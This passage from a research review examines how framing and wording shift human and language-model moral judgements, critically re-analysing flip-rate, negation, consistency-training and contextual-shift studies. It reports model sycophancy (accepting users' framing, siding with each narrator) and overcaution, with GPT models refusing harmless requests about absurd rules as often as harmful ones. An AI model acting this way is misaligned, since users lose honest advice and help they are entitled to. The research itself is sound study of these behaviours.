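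Even a correct figure for how many people would change their answer overstates the chance of error due to order, because someone who would change is wrong in only one of the two orders. If both orders are equally common, a 22% chance of changing means an 11% chance of being wrong for this reason. This supports Demaree-Cotton. But people who give the same answer every time may be wrong every time, so the 80% measures stability, not accuracy.

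The averages also depend on which experiments are included. Demaree-Cotton left out questions about what people would choose or prefer, including the original disease problem, because they aren't directly about right and wrong. McDonald and colleagues included the disease problem, which supplied nearly half of their results. Their average for other cases was only slightly lower, though, at d = 0.46 against 0.55. If weak results often go unpublished, Demaree-Cotton's average may exaggerate how much framing matters.

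Real situations may involve several frames at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgement, the chance that at least one would change it would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton considers this worry but points out that nobody had tested how such effects combine, and they could also cancel out.

Most of the experiments use strange dilemmas on which people have no firm view. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes, and Demaree-Cotton expects the same of everyday moral beliefs. No wording is likely to persuade most people that torturing a child for fun is fine. But people sometimes face hard choices with a great deal at stake, and McDonald and colleagues reasonably say that even a smaller risk of error may then mean their judgements need further support. The evidence gives us good reason to distrust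 a single verdict on an unfamiliar dilemma, but much less reason to distrust every moral judgement people make.

People's judgements about what matters may also be more stable than their judgements about what to do. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses an earlier experiment in which framing did not affect people's judgements about whether features of a case were morally relevant. Someone could agree under either wording that the fisherman's death counts against making the noise, and still give it more weight after reading the word "killed".

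### What a speaker's wording reveals

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie showed in 2006 that logically equivalent wordings may convey different information, contrary to what has been assumed so far. For example, a doctor can say that 80% of patients survive an operation or that 20% die. Speakers tend to mention whichever figure is higher than usual, and to describe things they like in positive terms. A listener can therefore learn something from the choice of words, which Sher and McKenzie call *information leakage*.

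Suppose half of all operations have a better survival rate than the usual treatment. Doctors describe 80% of the better operations and 40% of the worse ones by how many patients survive, and the rest by how many die. A patient who hears about survival should think there is about a 67% chance that the operation is one of the better ones (0.8/(0.8 + 0.4)). A patient who hears about deaths should put the chance at 25% (0.2/(0.2 + 0.6)). If the first patient agrees to the operation and the second hesitates, neither has made a mistake. They could be following the same decision rule with different beliefs about the operation.

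Sher, McKenzie and two colleagues later tested whether such inferences could produce a framing effect by themselves. They described a basketball player's record to some participants by shots made and to others by shots missed, then asked them to estimate the average for all players. People who read about shots made gave lower estimates, which made this player look better by comparison. The researchers then gave these estimates as background facts to new participants, who all read a neutral description of the player. These participants rated the player more highly if their estimate came from someone who had read about shots made, so the usual framing effect appeared even though none of them had seen the different wordings.

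Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that leakage explains their moral results too. In the disease problem, people might take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 will die" to mean at least 400, which would make the certain option better under the first description. But each participant answered two problems, one about lives saved and one about deaths, and if people were reading the numbers this way, wording should have mattered equally in both. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those that other people had given under the opposite wording. Experts on the problem would also know that the numbers were meant to be exact. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow, however, that the responses may have been rational in some other way.

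Vlaev (2018) argues in *Local Choices* that people can't represent absolute magnitudes, such as how good or likely an outcome is in itself, so they work out their preferences afresh in each context from the information available there. As a result, their choices are often consistent within one context but not between contexts. If moral judgement works this way, a change in wording could change a verdict even when it conveyed nothing new.

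In the shark case, the wording can convey little, because participants already know that five swimmers will live and the fisherman will die. The word "killed" might suggest that the question's writer disapproves, but that is much weaker evidence about what Carl should do than a doctor's attitude is about an operation. It might also suggest that Carl wants the fisherman dead, though Horvath points out that nothing in the story supports this. Each participant saw a randomly chosen wording, so the choice revealed nobody's opinion. A participant who knew that would have no reason to read anything into it.

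## Language models under changes of presentation

Researchers ask a language model for its verdict on each of a set of dilemmas, change the presentation while trying to keep the relevant facts the same, and ask again in a separate conversation. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that change. Researchers can measure it directly because the model has no memory of the first version when it answers the second. Psychologists can rarely ask one person about the same dilemma in two wordings, because the first answer affects the second.

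A flip rate means little by itself, because a model may also give different answers to an identical prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called the *temperature*. Suppose a model blames Anna for a quarrel in 90% of its answers and Ben in the other 10%. If we give it the same prompt twice, the two answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Researchers call the rate of such disagreement the *noise floor*, and only a flip rate above it is evidence that an alteration had an effect.

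### Quarrels from Reddit

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, altered each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, and six added a remark meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

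Four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that more information was needed. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. The last column of the table gives the noise floor, the share of original posts on which the three runs did not all give the same verdict.

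| | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive remarks | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

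Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the verdict flips after surface edits to noise, because the flip rate was 7.5% and the noise floor was 8.3%. But three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than a single run has to differ from the usual verdict. The model that blames Anna 90% of the time would disagree with itself in 27% of sets of three runs (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³), but a fourth run would differ from the majority of the first three only about 12% of the time. If the verdicts on each uncertain post vary between only two options, the flip rate should be compared with between a third and two-thirds of the reported noise floor, or roughly 3% to 5.5%. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own. This is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate of 7.3% was well above even its reported noise floor.

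In 58% of flips, the verdict on the narrator reversed, from blamed to blameless or the other way round. In the rest, the verdict changed in some other way, such as from blaming the narrator alone to blaming everyone. Flips were concentrated in hard cases. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and posts on which a model gave different verdicts in identical runs were roughly twice as likely to flip when altered.

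Some changes of verdict may have been justified. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" admits a pattern, which gives a reader some reason to blame the narrator more. A change caused by the narrator sounding confident is harder to defend. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed no one. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. Across the whole collection, remarks like this one raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, although they were meant to lower it.

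### Does a new narrator change the case?

The flip rate of 24.3% for changes in point of view is far above the noise, but the change of narrator may not explain most of it. The original posts were in the first person. One of the two rewrites kept the first person and removed the forum's slang, so that "AITA" became "Am I at fault?", and it still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The other moved to the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3%, only six percentage points more.

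Both rewrites also came with new answer labels. For the original posts, a model that blamed both sides had to choose "Everyone Sucks Here", while for the rewrites it could choose a label such as "Everyone at fault". Someone might reasonably apply the second label to two tired parents but not the first. Even labels with no meaning of their own can matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". To separate the effect of the labels from that of the rewriting, van Nuenen and Sachdeva would have needed a version that kept the original post and changed only the labels.

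Even a change of narrator alone might convey different information, as a doctor's choice to report survival rates or death rates can. For example, a man might write that his sister "threw a tantrum" when he sold their late mother's piano. A neutral third-person version might say that he sold the piano and his sister became upset. The sale is the same, but the first version shows some contempt for the sister and gives only his word for what happened. A neutral narrator has no obvious motive to shade the story, so a reader could reasonably reach different verdicts on the two versions.

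The direction of the flips fits this explanation. After the change in point of view, models blamed one side alone less often and everyone or no one more often, as we would expect if the rewrites had removed a slant in the originals. But the new labels could have had the same effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that rewriting a story can subtly change how much responsibility it implies, how noticeable people's intentions are and how distant the people seem, and that these changes may matter morally. So the flip rate of 24.3% shows that the models' verdicts depend heavily on presentation, but we can't tell from it how many flips were mistakes.

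### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions but not the posts. On 100 original posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict. When a slightly shorter version of the instructions moved to the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model, 22.5% changed. When the models received only the post, without instructions, 55% changed, and the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

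They conclude that instructions affect verdicts more than the way the story is told. The comparison is shaky because they chose these posts to make four kinds of verdict equally common, which over-represents the unstable kinds. Also, when a model received only a story, with no instruction to judge anyone, it often gave support and practical advice, and a separate model had to infer a verdict from the reply. A supportive reply doesn't necessarily mean that the model's judgment of who was at fault had changed.

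The other two changes are more troubling because the models were judging the same facts each time. Extra reasoning barely improved consistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of explicit instructions 69.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3.

### "Should" and "should not"

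Negation allows a stricter test, because logic limits which pairs of answers make sense. Anyone who agrees that a man should rob a store has to disagree that he should not. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put 14 dilemmas to 16 models. In one, a repairman can't pay for surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree that he should rob it and, in separate prompts, that he should not. Each model answered each version 30 times.

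| | Disagreed with "should" | Disagreed with "should not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 76% | 77% | 153% |
| Eight US commercial models | 75% | 34% | 109% |
| Four Chinese models | 63% | 21% | 84% |

A model that always rejected exactly one of the two statements would have a total of 100%. The small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, rejected about three-quarters of the proposals both with and without the word "not". Elkins and Chun count a rejection of "should not" as support for the act, so by their measure these models' support rose from 24% to 77% when "not" was added. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the instability in the seven models they tried, so random sampling doesn't explain it.

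A total near 100% does not rule out reversals in individual cases. The US commercial models rejected the claim that the repairman should rob the store in 60% of their answers, but they rejected the claim that he should *not* rob it in 98%.

Rejecting both statements can be coherent. If you may go for a walk this afternoon but don't have to, it is false that you should go and false that you should not. This probably explains few of the results, since two human coders who read 198 answers found only one that treated the act as permissible but not required.

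The coders found a more serious problem with the measure. Of 102 answers that it counted as supporting the act, 39 did not support it, and 25 of those opposed it. A model might reject the claim that the man should not rob the store and then explain why robbery would be wrong. The decision and the reasoning conflicted in 13% of the answers the coders read, and in 32% of those from the small models. The required format put the decision before the reasoning, which may have encouraged these conflicts. Using the coders' labels, an estimated 34% of answers supported the act with the "should" wording and 26% with "should not". Many apparent changes of moral view were therefore failures to handle the question.

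The commercial models varied a good deal. Elkins and Chun's index of instability is the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates of apparent support across four phrasings, two of which also added the goal of saving the daughter. The index was 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning seemed to help more here than with the Reddit posts, since Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. Newer models have since replaced these too.

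### A preference for "no"

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a bias in larger models that resembles the small models' tendency to reject whatever they read. The researchers gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models that newer ones have since replaced (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike the people, the models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

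A bias toward answering "no" is easy to confuse with *omission bias*, a general preference for doing nothing. Suppose a model answers "no" 70% of the time when asked "Should I report my employer's fraud?" and 50% of the time when asked "Should I keep quiet about it?" The choice is the same, but the model favours reporting in 30% of its answers to the first question and 50% of its answers to the second. The bias toward "no" causes this 20-point gap. The average of 40% might come from a preference for inaction or from a view about whistle-blowers. To identify an omission bias, researchers need a range of dilemmas and a comparison with people.

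Nothing about an employer's fraud could justify the 20-point gap. A preference for inaction is easier to defend, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. But Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for moral rules can't fully explain their preference.

Both biases persisted when Cheung and colleagues used everyday dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. To look for the source, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Only the version trained as a chatbot had strong biases; the other two were a version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that training a model to give answers people like can make its advice depend more on wording. People who rate one answer at a time would have no way to notice this, because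 each "no" may look sensible until they see the answer to the opposite question.

### Contradictions between whole answers

A model could also give the same verdict each time for incompatible reasons. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tried to detect this by translating models' answers into formal logic and comparing them in pairs. They wrote three prompts for each combination of four scenarios and three ethical theories, and gave them to three fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Gemini-based programs and human annotators translated the 108 answers.

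Their headline contradiction rate of 78% comes from 7 of 9 pairs in a single scenario. Across all 108 pairs, their tables imply 19 contradictions, or about 18%. They report no repeated runs of the same prompt, so there is no baseline for how much responses vary when the prompt stays the same.

The prompts also differed in content as well as wording. In the scenario with the 78% rate, someone tells a mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the shop. One prompt says that this lie violates a universal duty and asks whether it is morally correct. Another says that telling her the truth would put a rule above protecting a vulnerable person, and asks whether *that* is morally correct. A consistent judge could answer yes to one and no to the other. Some of the reported contradictions are also doubtful. In one of Llama's answers, the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and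 in another it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count these as inconsistent, but most people could accept both. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often models contradict themselves.

### More consistent, but not better

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, describe a model whose choices came to depend less on which option came first, but which did not become a better judge. At Google DeepMind, they trained a small version of Gemma 4 to argue about 156 dilemmas taken from nineteenth-century novels. A logic program had first confirmed that no action could satisfy both duties in any of the dilemmas. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then compared every pair twice, once in each order. Training rewarded the arguments that won, and a pair counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order.

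Training rewarded the model for good arguments, not for consistent verdicts. The researchers hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better, and tested this on three existing question sets. The table compares the model before and after training. The last column shows results for the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

| | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
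|---|---|---|---|
| Choice reversed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sided with the narrator from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training cut reversals on ambiguous dilemmas by more than half and made the model's advice much more direct. But the model still sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted users' assumptions slightly more often, and did a little worse on the fables. A larger model's scores for the same answers also showed a 4.3-point rise in acceptance of the user's framing.

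Siding with both narrators is usually inconsistent too. If Anna and Ben each describe their quarrel and the model tells each that the other was to blame, its verdict depends on who is speaking. The training made the model's choices more stable under swapping the options, but not under swapping the narrators. It also didn't make the model less sensitive to order in general. When the model judged which of two human-written arguments was better, swapping them reversed its preference 38.5% of the time after training, up from 29.9% before. As with Nozick's objective facts, we have to ask which changes leave a verdict the same.

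Stable answers can still be wrong, in models as in people. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two options, in both orders. It is right both times on 60 of them, wrong both times on 20, and changes its answer on the other 20, so 70% of its answers are right. If training makes it keep the right answer on those last 20, its accuracy rises to 80%. If training makes it keep the wrong one, its accuracy falls to 60%. The flip rate drops from 20% to zero either way. (AIR, the training method that uses anchors, is meant to prevent the second outcome.)

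De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the most readily available premise, which is the one the user supplied. For example, a man might ask how to stop his wife overreacting when he reads her messages. A hesitant answer might at least raise doubt about whether she is overreacting, while a decisive one can give him three firm steps for calming her down and keep them the same however he orders his question.

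The evidence comes from one small model, with a single run of each training method. Two variants of the training also made choices more stable under reordering without reducing the tendency to side with the narrator. The results show that a lower flip rate is not enough to establish that a model's moral judgement has improved. They don't show that directly rewarding consistent verdicts would make a model worse, because none of the training did that. The four examples in the prompt reduced reversals more than any of the training did, and made the model much less likely to side with both narrators. But with those examples it accepted the user's framing more than five times as often as before, which testing only the order of the options would not have revealed.

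## Whether language models respond to what matters morally

Good judgement requires a model to change its verdict when a morally relevant fact changes and to keep it otherwise. A model that gave every dilemma the same verdict would have a flip rate of zero, but it would treat a lie that hides a surprise party like a lie that hides an affair.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Julia Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, calls for testing whether models respond to morally relevant details and ignore irrelevant ones. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the paper distinguishes moral *performance*, giving appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, giving them on the basis of the considerations that matter. A model could perform well by repeating what it has read, since its training data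 include the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend unfamiliar cases in which testers can swap details in and out. For example, deceiving your husband is usually wrong, but not if you are planning his surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you do it on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should change its judgment because of the party but not because of the day.

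Some people reserve the term "moral competence" for agents with motives, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models don't have moral competence in this sense. The experiments below address only the weaker question of which facts influence a model's answers.

### Finding the relevant facts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most test cases make the morally relevant facts too easy to find. These cases leave out irrelevant details like the weather and the furniture, use words such as "steal" that signal what is at stake, and end with an explicit choice, so the model has much less to work out for itself.

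In a first experiment, Kilov and colleagues gave 12 published cases to six models and to members of the public. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. Four of the six models beat the public at picking out the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with about a 58% chance of beating a human answer in a comparison.

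The second experiment used 12 new cases with less loaded language and some irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the public at finding the relevant features fell from 53% in the first experiment to about 41%, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 54% to 47%. Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than the public. The other three models and a group of professional philosophers did about as well as the public.

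The irrelevant details may not explain the whole drop, because the two experiments also used different cases, different human answers and different judges. Judges may also have reacted to style. Both experiments favoured the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer.

A better design adds the noise to the same cases. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a follow-up of this kind, which Lazar ran with some of the same colleagues on 1,000 generated cases. They asked newer models to list the relevant features of each case, then surrounded the case with irrelevant detail, an unrelated chat or deliberate distractions, and asked again. The lists largely matched. Lazar concludes that the models "see right through the noise", though he allows that the test may be too easy. The test wasn't trivial, since a model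 with only half a billion parameters did badly on the noisy cases.

Matching lists could both omit the same important fact, so it helps to compare models with experts too. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing what a good analysis should cover. When models discussed the dilemmas, the best ones covered about 70% of the philosophers' points. When models wrote marking schemes themselves, GPT-5.4 covered 88% and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89%. Comparing marking schemes is fairer, because a good essay doesn't mention everything that might matter. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86%, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long list will probably include most of what an expert would mention, and the measure doesn't penalise irrelevant points.

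A model can also list every relevant fact and still change its verdict because of an irrelevant one. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional remarks shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The trolley experiments on physical force suggested that people have a similar problem.

Models can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a relevant fact. Lazar describes another experiment in which users asked for help getting round a rule that was unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in ways that would harm nobody. In control cases, refusal was justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. Grok helped in most of them, including many where the request was obviously harmful. Claude and Gemini were less consistent across the two kinds of case but better at telling them apart, although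 they too refused some people whom they should have helped.

### Adding consequences, suffering or family ties

The largest of these experiments on relevant changes is reported in Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). They started from MoralChoice, a 2023 collection by Scherrer and colleagues whose harder part contains 680 dilemmas. Each dilemma tests one of ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Do not kill" and "Do not deceive". Sauter and Schirmer kept dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule. GPT-4o then wrote up to three altered versions of each, which the researchers checked by hand. The resulting dataset, *Contextual MoralChoice*, has 302 base dilemmas.

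In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The first alteration states a benefit of breaking the rule, here that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The second describes suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as the hostages' terrified screams on a recording. The third makes the hostages your family. There are 269 dilemmas with added consequences, 138 with vivid suffering and 178 with family or other close ties.

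Sauter and Schirmer put each version to 22 models 60 times, using three forms of question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions of each. Averaging over these answers removes much of the influence of the question's format. The *contextual preference shift*, or CPS, is then

CPS = P(break the rule, altered version) − P(break the rule, base version).

If a model would kill the gang leader in 18 of 60 answers about strangers and 24 of 60 about its family, its shift for that dilemma is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. A shift of this size changes the model's preferred action if the share of answers in which it would kill rises from 0.45 to 0.55, but not if the share rises from 0.05 to 0.15, because the model still follows the rule in most of its answers.

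On the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all of them became more likely to break it in each altered version, and most average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules more strictly to begin with shifted about as much as the others. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more. Reasoning before answering made little difference to GPT-5.1 but reduced the effect of added consequences on Qwen3-8B from 0.175 to 0.116.

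The weight the models gave to good consequences also depended on which rule was at stake. Adding good consequences raised their willingness to disable someone by an average of 0.139, but their willingness to cheat by only 0.004. Their judgment of cheating barely changed, at least for the benefits on offer.

These shifts are in a sensible direction, because preventing further crimes is a reason to stop the gang's leader. A model whose answers never changed would not be responding to that reason. However, every alteration was meant to make breaking the rule more attractive, so a model that became more permissive whenever a story got more dramatic would produce the same pattern. It would have helped to include facts that favor keeping the rule, such as that the leader's death would probably provoke the gang to kill the hostages.

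Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that the experiment also has no irrelevant alterations for comparison. Suppose that mentioning the colour of the gang's van raised a model's willingness to kill by 4 points, and mentioning further crimes raised it by 10. Only 6 of the 10 points would then be a response to the crimes in particular. The lack of a comparison is a serious problem for the results on vivid suffering, because Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional remarks can change models' responses a lot. It matters less for family ties. The base dilemmas average 36 words, compared with 38 for those with family ties, 46 for those with consequences and 49 for those with suffering, so extra text can hardly explain why models' responses changed when strangers became relatives.

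### Do people set the standard?

To compare the models with people, Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas. Each participant saw one version of each dilemma, and the researchers calculated shifts from the share who chose to break the rule. The table shows the average shifts, with models grouped by whether their developers had released the weights.

| | Consequences | Vivid suffering | Family ties |
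|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 dilemmas | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Open models, 108 dilemmas | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Closed models, 108 dilemmas | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.063 |

Family ties had the largest effect on people and consequences the smallest, while consequences had the largest effect on most models. The order among people is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, 0.04 to 0.18 for suffering and 0.05 to 0.19 for family). Sauter and Schirmer suggest that telling participants to go with their gut feeling may have weakened the effect of consequences, which people tend to weigh more slowly.

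Agreement with people on the base dilemmas did not predict agreement on the shifts. GPT-4o Mini matched the human preference on 13 of the 20 base dilemmas, the most of any model tested, while OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, matched it on only 7. But OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's when the alteration added consequences (0.52, against 0.40 for GPT-4o Mini) or suffering (0.61 against 0.50).

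This result is weaker than it looks because the survey was too small to measure human shifts well in single dilemmas. With 132 participants and four versions, about 33 people answered each version. The standard error of a shift in one dilemma is therefore about 12 percentage points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would show only a modest correlation with figures this noisy. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant. Only 6 of the 66 correlations that Sauter and Schirmer report are significant, and chance alone would produce about three. How well models match people's verdicts may well differ from how well they match people's shifts, but showing this would require a much larger survey.

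Some individual dilemmas are more informative. One is about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Adding consequences changed people's judgments moderately but completely reversed some models' choices. Other dilemmas involve someone who has received an explicit order, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. In these cases, all three alterations changed people's judgments a good deal but hardly changed the models' judgments. Sauter and Schirmer think the models' training to follow instructions may be responsible. If so, the models are treating an order inside a story as if it were an order to them, which would be a mistake regardless of how people judged the case.

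Shifts in human judgement can thus draw attention to a difference that needs explaining. They can also be used to test whether a model predicts how people will react, which is useful to anyone who wants its advice to seem reasonable. Neither use shows that the people are right. Kilov and colleagues give the example of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. Sauter and Schirmer also warn against treating human judgement as the ideal, since a model trained to match it might learn people's bias towards their own group. In addition, their participants were mostly young Europeans.

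Family ties are the hardest case. Many people, including some philosophers, think a mother may break a law for her own child that she shouldn't break for a stranger. An AI system has no children of its own, but when a mother asks it for advice, it has good reason to take her relationship to her child into account as a fact about her situation. If a hospital uses the same system to decide which patient gets a bed, the system should give no weight to the fact that one patient is the manager's daughter. A single target for how much family ties should change the system's answers would be wrong in one of these settings, even if it came from a perfect survey.

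Lazar prefers to ask whether an answer is reasonable, meaning that it is well argued and falls within the range of views a society accepts. This standard avoids declaring one answer to each dilemma correct and would allow two models to give family ties different weights. But human opinion still sets the range, which in the past has included some terrible views.

Sauter and Schirmer propose adjusting a model's sensitivity to suit its job, since a model used for legal work might need less and a personal assistant more. They recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it read the base and altered versions of each dilemma and averaged the differences. They then added multiples of that average to the model's activity, or subtracted them, as it read new dilemmas. Subtracting lowered the shifts to zero or below, and adding raised them. Scores on tests of general ability fell by one to three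 percentage points.

However, the adjustment seems to make the model stricter or more lenient in general, without changing its sensitivity to particular facts. For consequences, each unit added made the model about 2.2 points more willing to break the rule in the altered dilemmas and 2.5 points more willing in the base ones. The figures for suffering (2.6 and 2.8) and family ties (1.7 and 2.0) are just as close. A developer who applied the adjustment to every conversation would therefore shift both verdicts and leave the gap between them about the same.

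AIR, the training method that uses anchors, also draws on MoralChoice but trains for invariance. The two aims need not conflict. AIR could let a model spare the gang leader when the hostages are strangers and kill him when they are family, provided that the graders accept both answers, just as it could accept a long answer to one prompt and a short answer to another. The aims would conflict if a developer put the two versions in one group and graded both against a single verdict, because AIR would then train the model to ignore the family tie as if it were only a change in wording.

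### Values and surface features

In all these experiments the model gives its own verdict, but an AI assistant often has to work out what somebody else values from their choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, these doctors all work in family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient values good explanations or that she likes family doctors, and the two conclusions lead to different recommendations when she needs a surgeon.

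The Deep Value Benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. Let v₁ and v₂ be two values and s₁ and s₂ two surface features, such as formal and informal language. In every example, the user chooses an option with v₁ and s₁ over one with v₂ and s₂. The test question then swaps the surface features, so that the model must predict whether the user would choose

v₁ with s₂, or v₂ with s₁.

The *deep value generalisation rate* is the share of questions on which the model gives the answer that follows the value rather than the one that follows the surface feature.

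The values were six of Ross's prima facie duties and five values from Schwartz's theory. GPT-4o proposed the surface features, and the researchers kept 20 pairs that people rated as shallow, widely applicable and roughly equal in appeal. The choices covered eight areas, including healthcare, law and finance. People who knew which value a user preferred predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, so the values were visible in the descriptions.

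Nine models answered about 105,000 questions and followed the value in 30% of them. All nine were below 50%, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On average, larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. The rate also varied by value, and was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism, which in Schwartz's theory is concern for all people and for nature. When the models reasoned step by step, the overall rate fell to 25%, and their explanations often mentioned the surface features. When the prompt told them to follow the underlying value, the overall rate rose to 33%.

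The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. In Lazar's follow-up, newer models listed much the same relevant features of a written case with or without added noise, but inferring one person's values from a list of choices is a different skill.

The examples in the basic test don't settle which feature the user cared about, so the low rate doesn't show that the models answered wrongly. Suppose that, before seeing any choices, a model assigns a 30% chance that the user is choosing by value and a 70% chance that she is choosing by style. Both explanations predict every example equally well, so after 40 examples the chances are still 30% and 70%. Extra examples wouldn't help such a model, and the nine models did score about 30% whether they saw 5, 20 or 40. If 70% of such users do choose by style, always predicting by style would be correct 70% of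 the time but score zero on the benchmark.

As with invariant causal prediction, a single environment is not enough, but a few choices in which the value and the surface feature conflict would help a great deal. Suppose a user who cares about the value follows it in 90% of such choices, while a user who cares about style follows it in 10%. One choice in favour of the value then multiplies the odds that the user cares about the value rather than style by nine, and two such choices multiply them by 81.

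Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. They also call a perfect link between value and surface feature a worst case, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores. Some of their surface features aren't obviously superficial. One pair contrasts an AI tool that adjusts to its users with one that always behaves the same way, and a lawyer might have serious reasons to prefer either.

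The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because once the prompt tells a model to follow the value, it no longer matters how many users choose by style. A model that couldn't work out the value and guessed would score 50%, so a score of 33% means the surface feature influenced the answers despite the instructions. The models recognised the values accurately when the prompt named them, which suggests that their difficulty was in inferring the value from the examples.

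In the basic test, the models also had no good way to express doubt. An assistant that had seen the patient choose only talkative family doctors could ask her which of the two things she cared about, but the prompt allowed only "Option A" or "Option B" as a reply.

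## Tests for telling sensitivity from spurious correlation

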